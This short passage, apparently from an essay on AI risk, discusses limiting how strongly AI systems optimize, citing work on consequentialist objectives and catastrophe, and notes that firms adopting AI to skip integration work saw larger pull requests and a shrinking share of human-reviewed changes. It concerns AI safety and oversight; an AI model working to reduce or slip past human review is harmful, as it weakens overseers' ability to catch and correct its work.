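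*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting how strongly a system optimizes. Giving the system a narrow task is a practical way to do that, but people then have to connect the pieces and carry out the plan themselves. Firms may adopt AI precisely to avoid this work. At the company that wanted to double its output, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 while the share of changes that people reviewed shrank.
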